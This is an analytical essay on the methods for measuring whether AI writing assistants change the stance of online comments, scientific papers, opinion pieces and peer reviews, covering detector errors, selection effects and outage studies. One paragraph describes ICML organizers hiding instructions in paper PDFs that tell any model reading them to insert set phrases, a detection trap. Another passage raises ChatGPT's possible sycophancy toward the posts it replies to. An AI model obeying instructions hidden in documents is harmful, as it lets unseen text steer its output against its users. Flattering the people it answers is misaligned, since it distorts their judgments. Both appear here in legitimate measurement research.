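A *placebo test* repeats an analysis with a false date, when the supposed cause could not have had an effect. Wang and colleagues ran three and report that none shows polarization before ChatGPT. This is evidence against a long-running trend toward polarization, but regression to the mean would produce the same results.

One test moves the release date back a year, to November 30, 2021. Autumn 2021 then becomes the treated group's "before" period, so regression to the mean should make both sides appear to move inward. Liberals moved by +0.0033 and conservatives by −0.0030, almost exactly the reverse of the main result.

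Another test moves the date back six months to compare spring with summer. The classification window opened on June 1, 2021, so both sides should appear to move outward that summer, when comments that leaned their way by chance began to count toward their classification. They did, with liberals moving by −0.0033 and conservatives by +0.0018. In 2022, when no window opened, the shifts were only +0.0003 for liberals and −0.0002 for conservatives.

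The remaining test uses the midterm election of November 8, 2022 as its date and stops at the end of that month. The comparison months from 2021 lie entirely inside the window, so regression to the mean should have no effect. The results are small and in the liberal direction, at −0.0009 for liberals and −0.0004 for conservatives.

Another possibility is that partisans move toward the center every winter and ChatGPT prevented this in 2022. The test that moves the date back a year is also evidence against this. Its comparison group is presumably the winter of 2020–21, when liberals moved by −0.0003 and conservatives by −0.0001. That winter may have been unusual because it followed a presidential election and included the attack on the US Capitol, but the published data contain no second example of the supposed seasonal pattern.

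The placebo tests therefore don't rule out regression to the mean, and if anything they support it. The paper's check with stricter cutoffs for calling someone liberal or conservative doesn't rule it out either, because the labels still come from the same months. It would be better to classify authors only by their comments from June to August 2021, so that all four periods being compared fall outside the months used for labeling. The outward shift would be much more convincing if it still appeared. There could also be a small real effect in addition to the one produced by regression to the mean.

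The decline in hostility does not have this problem. The researchers did not sort authors by hostility, and hostility barely changed in the first winter, so nearly all of the decline happened after ChatGPT's release. But an election campaign was ending in the months just before the release, and people may have calmed down once it was over. The placebo test for the midterm election covers only slant, so it can't rule this out.

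### A detector that always flags 30%

To identify AI-assisted comments, Wang and colleagues used a detector that OpenAI published in 2019, which estimates the probability that a person wrote a text. They classed the 30% of comments with the lowest probabilities as AI-assisted. That rule flags 30% of the sample no matter how many people used ChatGPT, and three of the sample's four periods ended before ChatGPT existed.

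There is also little reason to think that the true share was near 30% in the first three months after the release. In the r/ADHD study, Pangram flagged none of the 100 posts from 2023, although that is a different forum and a small sample.

The detector's scores are also strange. It gives half of the comments by partisan authors a probability below 0.165 of being human-written, even though most predate ChatGPT. The paper's example of an AI-assisted comment, whose author credits ChatGPT, scores 0.13. A quarter of comments score below 0.009, so the 30% cutoff is probably well under 0.13. In that case, the rule would class the example as human-written.

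Random errors do average out over millions of comments, as Wang and colleagues argue, but the detector's errors may not be random. The flagged comments are longer and contain more passive verbs, and some people have always written that way. If the detector misclassifies their writing as AI, it will do so every time, and a larger sample won't correct the error.

The evidence that occasional commenters took up ChatGPT has a similar weakness. In the winter of ChatGPT's release, inactive liberals' comments became 0.2 words shorter, and the estimated probability that they were human-written rose slightly. The 3.1-word increase cited as evidence is relative to the change the winter before, when their comments became 3.2 words shorter.

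Selection could also explain that. An occasional commenter counts as liberal or conservative only if at least one comment in the window contained a scored phrase, and a long comment is more likely to contain one. The researchers may therefore have picked people during a period when those people happened to write long comments.

Regression to the mean can't explain the finding about replies, since it would make replies to allies more moderate too, but the posts' topics might. A reply to a post about gun violence is likely to contain the phrase "gun violence", which counts as liberal whatever the replier's position. Flagged replies are also longer, so they have more room to repeat the post's vocabulary. Wang and colleagues could test this by running the same analysis on replies from 2021, before ChatGPT's release. If flagged replies leaned toward the posts they answered even then, ChatGPT's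 sycophancy can't be the reason.

### When did an author start using AI?

The Reddit study uses the day of ChatGPT's release as the "treatment" date for everyone, even though some authors started using ChatGPT months later and others never did. Comparing each author's texts before and after that author's own first use would be more precise. Researchers rarely know when that was, so they have to infer it from the text, and panels of scientists show how this inference can go wrong.

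Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal accepts them. They counted an author as an AI user from the first paper whose abstract their detector flagged. Using author fixed effects and a comparison group of similar non-users, they found that authors posted 36% to 60% more papers after adopting AI, depending on the archive.

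Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, object that this way of dating adoption creates an apparent rise in output by itself. Suppose a scientist is equally likely to post one paper or three in a month, and a useless detector has a 10% chance of flagging each paper. A month with one paper has a 10% chance of producing a flag, and a month with three papers has a 27% chance. The month of the first flag therefore tends to be productive, averaging 2.46 papers. The months before it, which by definition had no flags, average 1.90, and the months after it average 2. Output seems to jump and then settle at a higher level than before, although the scientist never changed anything.

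Renault and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with no true effect. They also found it in the real data when they flagged papers at random, when they flagged papers with neutral keywords, and when they used only years before ChatGPT.

Kusumegi and colleagues had themselves warned that the date of adoption might depend on productivity. The reply to the criticism, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), reports that the association remains in several analyses designed to avoid this problem. One dates adoption in one year and measures output in a different year. Another uses the intensity of AI use, so it needs no adoption date. The reply may well be right that the association remains, but the original estimates of 36% to 60% are no longer a good guide to its size.

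The same error could affect stance. If a detector tends to flag calm, orderly posts, a resident's first flagged post will usually come from one of her calmer days. Her writing will then seem to soften on the day she "adopted" an assistant, even if she has never used one. As with the labels on r/politics, the researcher has used the outcome to define the groups.

The study of biomedical scientists by Liu and colleagues compares everyone's papers from 2021–2022 with those from 2023–2024, so it doesn't need adoption dates. It also replaces the yes-or-no flag with an estimate of the share of sentences that AI generated. In papers from non-English-speaking countries, this share rose from 3.8% to 19.3%. The 3.8% is presumably mostly error, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022, but it can be subtracted as a baseline.

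Even this design can create a spurious link between AI use and output. For each scientist, the researchers took the highest estimated share of AI text in any of that person's papers in each period. The highest of ten noisy estimates tends to be larger than the highest of two, so a scientist who starts publishing more will also seem to use more AI. This could account for part of the modest association they report between AI use and productivity.

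Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, use the same kind of estimate and give each author a separate baseline in each field. They argue that this removes the detector's error, because an error that is constant for an author cancels out when they compare that author's papers with one another. But this doesn't remove errors that change over time. If a scientist picks up words typical of ChatGPT from colleagues' papers, her estimated AI use will rise even if she writes every sentence herself.

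Fixed effects also do not remove other changes in an author's work. Yan and Ni find that from 2023 onward, papers with more AI-like text became more "disruptive", meaning that later papers tended to cite them without citing the older work they built on. They interpret this as a change in how authors behave. But a scientist who moves to a new topic may use different words and be cited differently, and Yan and Ni acknowledge that such shifts could contribute. On the town forum, a resident who starts writing about parking instead of shop closures could likewise get a milder score without changing her opinion about either.

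A panel is more informative when researchers also have a model rewrite old texts, as in the calibration described earlier. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, compared 2.47 million papers by Chinese researchers in China with 331,000 by English-speaking researchers in the US and UK. With fixed effects for first authors, they found that in 2024 the Chinese group's abstracts shifted toward longer words and shorter sentences relative to the other group's. When they had several language models polish 1,000 abstracts Chinese researchers had written in 2020, the abstracts changed in the same direction.

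Researchers could do the same with old r/politics comments, using the ChatGPT of late 2022 or the closest available model. If rewriting moved liberal comments left and conservative comments right, it could explain the panel's outward shift without any change in belief. If it did not, either the authors changed or, as seems more likely here, the shift came from how the researchers classified them.

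## What does comparing flagged and unflagged documents show?

Rewriting can affect only texts that someone wrote with an assistant. If the town forum's flagged posts are milder than last year's average and its unflagged posts are not, the assistant is an obvious possible cause, because an outside event such as the offer of free parking should have softened both kinds of post. The comparison also works on an anonymous forum, since it doesn't require knowing who wrote each post.

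But the three forums with the same average, cases A, B and C, have already shown that even a perfect detector can't separate the explanations. In each case, the assisted posts average 52.5 and the others 60. With perfect detection, the gap is

$$\underbrace{\bar Y_{\text{flagged}}-\bar Y_{\text{unflagged}}}_{\text{gap}}=\underbrace{\bar Y_{\text{users}}(1,b_1)-\bar Y_{\text{users}}(0,b_1)}_{\text{rewriting effect}}+\underbrace{\bar Y_{\text{users}}(0,b_1)-\bar Y_{\text{others}}(0,b_1)}_{\text{selection}}$$

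*Selection* here is the difference between what the assistant's users and everyone else would have written unaided. In case A, the rewriting effect is −7.5 and selection is zero. In cases B and C, the rewriting effect is zero and selection is −7.5, because the users' own views were milder than other people's. Selection can also hide a rewriting effect. If the users would have averaged 67.5 unaided and the assistant lowered that by 7.5 points, both groups of posts would average 60.

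### What a detector reports

A detector has only the finished text, so it has to infer from the wording how someone wrote it. Pangram gives each text a likelihood of AI generation from 0 to 100% and one of three labels: human-written, mixed or AI-generated. "Mixed" means some segments look human and others don't. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* that this label doesn't show what the AI did. They also found an article labeled human-written that contained an apparently AI-generated quotation, which someone had probably sent to the reporter.

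Newer detectors estimate how heavily an assistant edited a text. *MIXDETECT* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes one that estimates, for each word, the probability that AI editing affected it and the size of the edit. Averaging over the text gives a scope $Q$, the share of words affected, and an intensity $M$, the average size of the edits to those words. Their product $S=QM$ is the overall amount of editing. A text has $S=0.1$ if an assistant lightly edited half the words ($Q=0.5$, $M=0.2$) or if it rewrote an eighth of them ($Q=0.125$, $M=0.8$). In the second case, the rewritten eighth could be the sentence that states the author's position.

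Given one edited word and one unedited word, MixDetect ranks the edited one higher 88.5% of the time. But its training labels don't cover deletions, because Bao and colleagues trained it on pairs of original and edited texts and labeled only the words in the edited version, as kept, substituted or inserted. This matters for stance because an assistant can soften a post just by cutting an insult, and every word that remains would then count as unedited.

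Some uses of AI leave nothing in the text to detect. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers for ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The organizers banned AI for some reviewers and allowed others to use it to understand papers and polish their own text. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 91.5% of the reviewers allowed to use AI said they had. In a sample of reviews from people randomly assigned to the policy allowing AI, Pangram labeled only about 65% as mixed or AI-generated. Part of the difference probably comes from reviewers who used AI only to understand the paper. A chatbot's explanation could have changed these reviewers' beliefs about the paper, and their reviews would still look entirely human.

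For reviewers under the ban, the mismatch goes the other way. Only 22.5% admitted to using AI, but Pangram labeled about 52% of the sampled reviews as mixed or AI-generated. Some reviewers may have been reluctant to admit it even anonymously, and the survey excluded people the organizers had caught. Pangram may also have flagged reviews written without AI. We can't tell from these figures how much each of these contributed to the gap.

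### How labeling errors shrink the gap

Suppose the forum's detector catches 70% of assisted posts and wrongly flags 2% of unassisted ones. With 40 assisted posts out of 100, the expected counts are:

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Assisted | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Unassisted | 1.2 | 58.8 | 60 |
| Total | 29.2 | 70.8 | 100 |

The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged posts that are assisted, which here is 28/29.2, or about 0.959. The *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of unflagged posts that are unassisted, which is 58.8/70.8, or about 0.831.

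Let $\mu_1$ be the average score of all assisted posts and $\mu_0$ the average of all unassisted ones. If the detector's mistakes have nothing to do with a post's score, each group's average is a blend of the two:

$$\begin{aligned}\bar Y_{\text{flagged}}&=\text{PPV}\,\mu_1+(1-\text{PPV})\,\mu_0\\ \bar Y_{\text{unflagged}}&=(1-\text{NPV})\,\mu_1+\text{NPV}\,\mu_0\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

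$$\text{observed gap}=(\text{PPV}+\text{NPV}-1)\,(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

On the forum, $\mu_1-\mu_0$ is −7.5, so the observed gap is 0.789 × −7.5, or about −5.9. A researcher who knows the error rates can divide by 0.789 to recover −7.5. This corrected gap is what a perfect detector would have found, and it still includes selection as well as rewriting.

The factor also depends on how many people use assistants. If only 2 posts in 100 were assisted, more than half the flagged posts would be false alarms, and the same detector would show a gap of about −3.1. As use rose from 2% to 40%, the gap would almost double, even if the assistant changed each post by the same amount.

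False alarms distort the comparison more than misses do when assisted texts are rare. ICML's organizers hid instructions in the PDFs of papers under the ban, telling any model that read the file to put two particular phrases in its output. This method identified AI use in about 1.5% of roughly 53,000 reviews, with about a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false positive. If 22.5% of the reviews involved AI, as the survey suggests, the method missed more than nine in ten of them. But its PPV would be almost 1 and its NPV about 0.79, which gives a factor of 0.79, the same as for the forum's detector.

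The trap catches only reviewers who gave the paper to a model and misses those who pasted in their own draft for polishing. The reviews it finds are therefore a poor sample of all AI-assisted reviews.

### When the errors depend on style or stance

The correction works only if the assisted posts that the detector catches have the same average score as those it misses. This is unlikely, because the more an assistant changes a post, the easier the post should be to detect. Suppose the assistant lowered 20 of the 40 posts by 3 points and the other 20 by 12, so the average change is still −7.5. If the detector catches all 20 heavily rewritten posts and 8 of the others, it still catches 28, and PPV and NPV are the same as before. But the observed gap is now −8.5, and the correction changes it to −10.8 instead of −7.5.

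False alarms can create a gap between flagged and unflagged documents even when nobody uses AI. Suppose nobody on the forum has an assistant, and that half of the 100 posts are calm and score 50, while the other half are angry and score 70. A detector that flags 10% of calm posts and 2% of angry ones will flag five calm posts and one angry one. The flagged posts average 53.3 and the rest 60.4, so the flagged posts seem 7.1 points milder.

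Detectors respond to style even when no AI is involved. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 pairs of documents from an English editing service. Each pair contained a manuscript by a non-native speaker and a professional editor's corrected version. For manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which they treat as human-written, the share flagged ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the detector. A detector that flags everything has a useless cutoff, although its scores could still rank texts correctly.

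The comparison between versions is more informative because the author and content are the same. After editing, Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while MAGE's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. A second table in the paper shows changes in the same directions but of somewhat different sizes. Among detectors that responded to editing, scores tended to change more with heavier editing. If residents who support the street closure write more polished prose, one detector would flag them too often and another too rarely, so the two would produce different stance gaps from the same posts.

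A detector's error rate on one type of text may also be wrong for another. *Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Fast-DetectGPT on about 17,000 *Washington Post* articles from 2012 to 2017. The detector correctly classified 97% of them as human-written, a false-alarm rate of about 3%, compared with 25% for the unedited manuscripts of Park and colleagues. The studies may have used different settings, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on an error rate from a developer's website.

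Texts that combine human and AI work further complicate the comparison. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested a new detector on peer reviews. The detector had no false positives among human reviews and caught nearly all AI-written ones, but it often flagged reviews that a person had written and a model had only polished. The flagged group can therefore contain both models' opinions and people's opinions in a model's wording, and the rewriting effect may be very different for the two.

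Human editing can hide AI use. Bao and colleagues found that their estimate of AI editing falls when humans revise generated text but barely changes when they revise human text. Some generated texts will therefore fall below a detector's cutoff, depending on how much their authors change them. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, had researchers edit abstracts for a hypothetical conference, with rewards for acceptance. When the researchers did not know where an abstract came from, they changed AI-generated ones less than human-written ones, partly because they found them more readable. If this is typical, authors who like the assistant's version will edit it less, and their texts are more likely to be flagged than those of authors who dislike it. The flagged texts would then overrepresent cases in which the assistant's wording suited the author.

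### Who writes opinion pieces with AI

Newspapers show how different the users of assistants can be. Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025, and it labeled 9.1% as mixed or AI-generated. They also analyzed 44,803 opinion pieces from the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, where the flagged share rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025.

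Veteran columnists account for very few of the flagged pieces, with less than 0.5% of their work flagged. Most of the 219 authors with a flagged piece were occasional contributors, and politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates. If the flagged pieces scored as more cautious in stance, the AI assistant might be the cause, but an executive with a company to protect may also write more cautiously than a columnist whose job is to have strong opinions. The topics differ too. In 2025, Pangram flagged 9% of opinion pieces on science and technology, well above the overall rate.

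Russell and colleagues measured how much newspapers use AI but did not compare stances. Ansari and colleagues came closer by studying opinion articles from 25 English-language outlets between 2020 and 2024. They counted an article as AI-generated only if at least two of three detectors agreed, and found that such articles increased tenfold at local papers after ChatGPT's release. They then compared the language of about 600 paragraphs that one of the detectors, GPTZero, had most confidently classified as human or AI. Several stylistic features differed, but subjectivity and polarity (how positive or negative the wording is) did not differ significantly.

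This is weak evidence that AI doesn't change stance. Polarity measures tone, and if the assistant makes praise warmer and criticism harsher, the changes can average out to near zero. The paragraphs also came from different authors writing on different subjects, and those differences could have canceled out a real effect. Choosing the paragraphs that GPTZero classified with the highest confidence also probably left out lightly edited ones.

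### Two reviews of the same paper

Researchers can remove some of these differences by comparing texts about the same thing. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews. Each paper gets several reviews, scored on a scale up to 10. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports the results of running Pangram's own detector on the 2026 reviews.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* used these labels to select about 9,000 papers with one review labeled fully human and one labeled fully AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43 and the human ones 4.13. The abstract describes this as "a full point higher", but the difference is 0.3 points. Based on a model's classification of the comments, human reviews were 58% more likely to criticize a paper's clarity, while AI-generated reviews were 136% more likely to comment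 on reproducibility.

Matching reviews by paper rules out the possibility that AI-generated reviews gave higher scores because they covered better papers. This matters because Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that AI-generated reviews gave lower scores to papers containing more AI text. Matching also holds the subject constant, which a comparison of newspaper articles doesn't.

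But the reviewers are still different people, and all three cases from the town forum remain possible. A reviewer may have thought a paper deserved a 4 but given it a 5 to match the model's draft, which would be rewriting. A reviewer may have read a flattering AI summary and come to think better of the paper, which would be a belief effect. Or the reviewers who use AI may be the lenient, hurried or inexperienced ones, who would have given higher scores anyway.

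ICLR's rules affect which reviewers used AI. Its policy allowed reviewers to use a language model if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, however, states that ICLR prohibited AI-generated reviews, which would mean that these reviewers broke the rules.

Earlier reviews from the same conference show a smaller gap in the same direction. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) analyzed 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024, at least 15.8% of which GPTZero identified as AI-assisted. When an AI-assisted review and a human review gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) puts the average difference at about 0.14 points. The 2026 gap is twice that, but this doesn't mean that models started giving higher scores. The 2024 study used a different detector and included reviews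 that were only partly AI-written, and more labeling errors alone would shrink the measured gap.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested how well human and AI-generated reviews predicted the conference's final decisions. For 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, they averaged the human and AI scores separately. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the human average ranked the accepted one higher 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the AI average. They interpret this as a drawback of relying on similar models. But papers had about four reviews each and only a fifth of all reviews were AI-generated, so the human average probably combined more scores on most of these papers. An average of more scores should predict better even if every reviewer is equally good.

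### Assigning the rules at random

The ICML study shows how strong selection can be. Pangram labeled 59% of reviews as human-written among reviewers who had asked for a ban on AI, and 29% among those who had asked for permission to use it. Among reviewers willing to accept either rule, the figures were 47% under the ban and 37% with permission. The rules changed what people did, but most of the 30-point difference between those who asked for the ban and those who asked for permission reflects differences between the people in the two groups.

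Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning some of the willing reviewers to one rule or the other. They found 940 papers with reviews from both groups. The permissive rule reduced the share of human-written reviews from 48.2% to 35.4%, but the average scores differed by 0.002 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

This is only weak evidence that the gap at ICLR is due to selection, because the rule changed the behavior of only about 13 reviewers in 100. Even a large effect on those reviewers would barely change the average score. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.067 to 0.071. Dividing both ends by 0.128, the change in the share of reviews with AI text, gives a range of −0.5 to +0.6 points for the effect of AI use. This assumes that the rules affected scores only through AI use and that Pangram measured the change correctly.

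The organizers also randomly moved a tenth of the papers whose authors allowed AI to the group where it was banned. The same calculation with those papers gives a narrower range, about −0.1 to +0.2 points. Adjusted for the length of the scale, the 0.3-point gap at ICLR would be somewhat under 0.2 points here, so the trial doesn't rule out an effect of that size. The trial also tested a milder use of AI, since even the permissive rule forbade reviewers to let a model judge a paper or write the review, although 36.5% of reviewers under that rule admitted to at least one forbidden use.

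### Old documents and the same author

Running the detector on documents from before ChatGPT's release gives its false-alarm rate for that corpus. Pangram flagged 5 (0.1%) of Russell and colleagues' 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022. If that rate has not changed, about 3% of the pieces it flagged in 2025 were false alarms. But spillover could have raised the rate since then.

A researcher can also use old documents to check whether false alarms depend on stance. If the 2021 posts that a detector scores highest are milder than the rest, some of the gap in 2025 probably has nothing to do with assistants. Five flagged articles are too few for this test, but the researcher can use the detector's numerical scores instead of its labels and compare the top tenth of old posts with the others. Old documents contain no assisted texts, so they can't show how many the detector misses. To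 study misses, the researcher could have a model rewrite some old documents, as in the calibration described earlier, and check whether the detector flags mainly the ones whose stance changed most.

Comparing flagged and unflagged texts by the same author is a more powerful check. Suppose each of the forum's 40 users also wrote one post without the assistant in the same month of 2025. Those posts would average 60 in case A, where the assistant softened the text, and 52.5 in cases B and C, where the users' own views were milder. The average within-author difference (flagged minus unflagged) would be −7.5 in case A and zero in the other two. Each author's belief is the same for both posts, so the comparison estimates the rewriting effect, $Y(1,b_1)-Y(0,b_1)$.

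Russell and colleagues collected data like this by following a set of reporters. Their average rate of flagged articles rose from about zero before 2023 to over 40% in 2025, which leaves many unflagged articles by the same people. One reporter seems to have republished older human-written stories in AI-assisted versions. The comparison excludes anyone who uses an assistant for everything, and if the unflagged articles contain undetected AI editing, the measured gap between the two groups will again be too small.

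People also choose when to use an assistant. A resident may ask for help with a careful post to the council but type her angry replies herself. If her careful posts would score 55 unaided and her angry ones 65, the assistant would seem to soften her writing by 10 points even if it didn't change the score of any post. Comparing only posts in the same discussion would hold the topic constant, but her mood could still differ between posts.

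## What does text or speech produced without an assistant show?

Researchers can largely avoid the problem of authors choosing when to get help by measuring what people write or say when no assistant is available. For the 40 residents who used an assistant on the town forum in 2025, this unassisted outcome is the closest measure of the missing score, $Y(0,b_1)$. That score would still be 60 in case A, where the assistant softened their posts, but would have fallen to 52.5 in case B, where their views softened.

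In case C it would also be 52.5, because the newcomers have always held milder views. To tell case C from case B, the councillor needs a 2024 measurement of the same people, from before they used an assistant.

An earlier measurement also helps when the setting affects what people say. Suppose the town holds a public meeting about the street every year and all 40 users in cases A and B speak at it. People are more polite face to face, so their statements score 6 points lower than the posts they would write unaided. If $g$ is the effect of the setting, the change from one meeting to the next is

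$$[Y(0,b_1)+g]-[Y(0,b_0)+g]=Y(0,b_1)-Y(0,b_0)$$

which is the belief effect. The statements average 54 at both meetings in case A, and fall from 54 to 46.5 in case B. A councillor who recorded only the second meeting might compare its 54 with the 60 from the 2024 forum. In case A she would wrongly conclude that residents' views had softened by 6 points and that the assistant explained only 1.5 of the 7.5.

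The subtraction works only if $g$ is the same in both years, so the two occasions need a similar format and audience. They also need to cover the same issue, since a resident's opinion of the parking plan doesn't reliably predict her opinion of the closure. And people must actually have not used the assistant, which a rule against it doesn't guarantee, as the ban at ICML showed.

### Exams, meetings, interviews and private ratings

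Supervised handwritten exams are probably the most reliable way to exclude assistants. But students write for an examiner, and if the marking scheme rewards balance, they will write balanced essays whatever they believe. Different students also take the exam each year, so a change in the average could come from a change in who takes it. Exams may be more useful for comparison with what the same students submit from home on a similar question. The difference would combine the effect of AI rewriting with the effect of the exam room. Researchers could estimate the exam-room effect by making the same comparison for years before ChatGPT.

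In live debates, people have to answer each other on the spot. Their unprepared replies are better evidence than speeches, because an assistant may have written a politician's opening speech. However, competitive debaters often argue for a side that the organizers chose.

An interviewer can ask what a person means, which helps when someone has a qualified view and struggles to express it. But the interviewer's presence may make people more polite, and interviews are expensive, so samples tend to be small. Researchers also have to score transcripts, and changes in transcription software can alter the transcripts. While studying speech on YouTube, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues noticed that "um" suddenly became more common in the site's transcripts around May 2020. They thought a change in YouTube's software was a more likely explanation than people hesitating more, so they transcribed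 all their recordings again with a single program.

If residents privately rate their support for the closure from 0 to 100, there is no prose for an assistant to soften, and their neighbors don't see the ratings. But a rating approximates what someone believes rather than what they would have posted, and the two can differ a lot, as people's survey answers and tweets did even before ChatGPT.

Survey answers may also be written with AI. A participant at home can paste an open question into a chatbot. The podcast study by Yakura and colleagues cites a 2026 article on recognizing and reducing "LLM pollution" in online behavioral research. Asking people to answer aloud makes using a chatbot harder, though they could still read out a generated answer.

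### When the service goes down

During outages and national blocks, people who would otherwise have used an assistant lose access to it. Their beliefs don't change back when the website stops working, so if a forum's posts suddenly became angrier when ChatGPT became unavailable, and milder again when it returned, rewriting would be the likely cause.

Italians lost access to ChatGPT from March 31 to April 28, 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, in Italy and other European countries. Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Daily data on Google searches and on Tor, a network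 that hides a user's location, also showed a significant increase caused by the ban, probably because people were looking for ways around it.

Many people may therefore still have an assistant during a block, so researchers need to check how much AI use fell. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues checked this for financial analysts in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, using measures that detect AI-generated text. During the ban, Italian analysts used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

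Both studies measured how much people produced, but their results also matter for studying stance, because if people write less without an assistant, those who still write may not be typical. Suppose ChatGPT goes down for a day in case B, where the 40 users' unaided posts would average 52.5. Thirty of the users, whose posts would average 50, wait until it is back. The other ten are too angry to wait, and their posts average 60. The councillor would see only these posts and wrongly conclude that she was in case A. She could avoid this mistake by comparing them with the same ten people's assisted posts from the week before, which would also average 60 because the assistant is faithful in case B.

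The expected change can also be very small. In case A, a block that cut the share of assisted posts from 40% to 30% would raise the forum's average by only 0.1 × 7.5 = 0.75 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20, a researcher would need about 11,000 posts from before the block and 11,000 from during it to have an 80% chance of detecting that change, but the town forum has 100 posts a year. Outages of a single service have also become less useful for studying unassisted writing, because a person who can't reach ChatGPT can now use one of many competitors.

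Outages can also show what people have learned from an assistant. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* describes customer-support workers whose software suggested replies. When the software went down unexpectedly, workers who had been using it still did better than workers who had never used it, apparently because they had learned some of the answers. This finding is about skill, so it doesn't show whether opinions carry over too.

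Researchers have begun to apply the method to people's judgments. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) uses unexpected ChatGPT outages to study whether AI makes small investors trade alike. A trade is a kind of unassisted outcome, and it may be a more reliable sign of belief than a post because the investor's own money is at stake. But an investor who asks ChatGPT which shares to buy and follows the answer may not have formed an opinion of her own.

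### Words that ChatGPT prefers

The largest body of evidence on language produced without an assistant comes from speech. The current version of *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* tracks podcasts up to April 2026 to test whether speakers have started using words that ChatGPT uses unusually often.

To identify those words, Yakura and colleagues had GPT models edit human-written texts with instructions such as "Please polish this text". They then counted how many documents contained each word before and after editing. If $p_{\text{human}}$ is the share of the originals that contain a word and $p_{\text{GPT}}$ the share of the edited versions, the word's score is

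$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{GPT}}}{1-p_{\text{GPT}}}-\ln\frac{p_{\text{human}}}{1-p_{\text{human}}}$$

A word that appears in 1 in 1,000 originals and 50 in 1,000 edited versions scores about 4. The main scores come from scientific abstracts and combine results from several models and instructions. "Delve" scored highest, at more than 4, and words such as "underscore", "boast" and "meticulous" scored above 2.5.

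To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers then built a comparison series, called a *synthetic control*, from words that GPT models neither favor nor avoid. They chose up to 100 words whose frequency had moved most like that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT's release, left out its closest synonyms, and weighted the rest so that their combined frequency matched that of "delve" before the release. The estimated effect is any gap that opens between the two afterward.

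They first tried this on 360,445 talks from the YouTube channels of research institutions, and use of "delve" rose above its comparison series. But academics often prepare their talks, so speakers could have been reading out sentences that ChatGPT wrote, which would be the rewriting effect in spoken form.

For unscripted speech, the researchers collected 1,407,131 podcast episodes. They dropped very short, very long and unusable recordings, as well as episodes where a ten-minute slice from the middle had fewer than two speakers or four exchanges. This left 931,450 episodes. They also trained a classifier to recognize spontaneous speech from the audio, using people's ratings of clips for hesitations, repetitions and filler words. The classifier was about 90% accurate, so some of the 824,634 episodes that passed are probably scripted.

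In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than expected from its comparison series, 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The estimates were 32% for education podcasts and 31% for business, but 9% for a sample from all categories and −7% for sports. Of the 36 words with the highest scores, 28 became more common, 13 of them by enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

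The study doesn't follow the same speakers over time, so new podcasts with more formal hosts could have contributed to the rise. But a shift toward such podcasts would have had to begin around ChatGPT's release, because the researchers repeated the analysis with earlier dates and found no such rise. *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, the smaller podcast study described earlier, compares 2019–2021 with 2023–2025, which makes it harder to separate ChatGPT's influence from a trend already under way.

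Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and later fell to 15% below the comparison series in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the sample from all categories. By then the word was widely known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began avoiding it. Unaided language can therefore move away from an assistant's style as well as toward it. On the town forum, a resident who doesn't want to sound like ChatGPT might make her posts blunter than she otherwise would.

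### From vocabulary to values

The same paper reports an experiment on whether a conversation with a chatbot can change a person's word choice. In a game, 496 people identified pictures from a chatbot's descriptions and then described the pictures aloud. The researchers had randomly chosen which of two synonyms the chatbot would use, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

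The podcasts and the experiment show that people adopt a model's vocabulary, often without realizing it, but not that they adopt its values. Yakura and colleagues leave open whether "more consequential associations and thinking patterns" spread the same way.

Vocabulary borrowed from AI can affect a stance score even when people speak without an assistant. If a word list counts "meticulous" as praise, a speaker who has picked up the word from ChatGPT will seem more favorable to whatever she is discussing. A researcher using such a list could then mistake a change in word choice for a change in belief.

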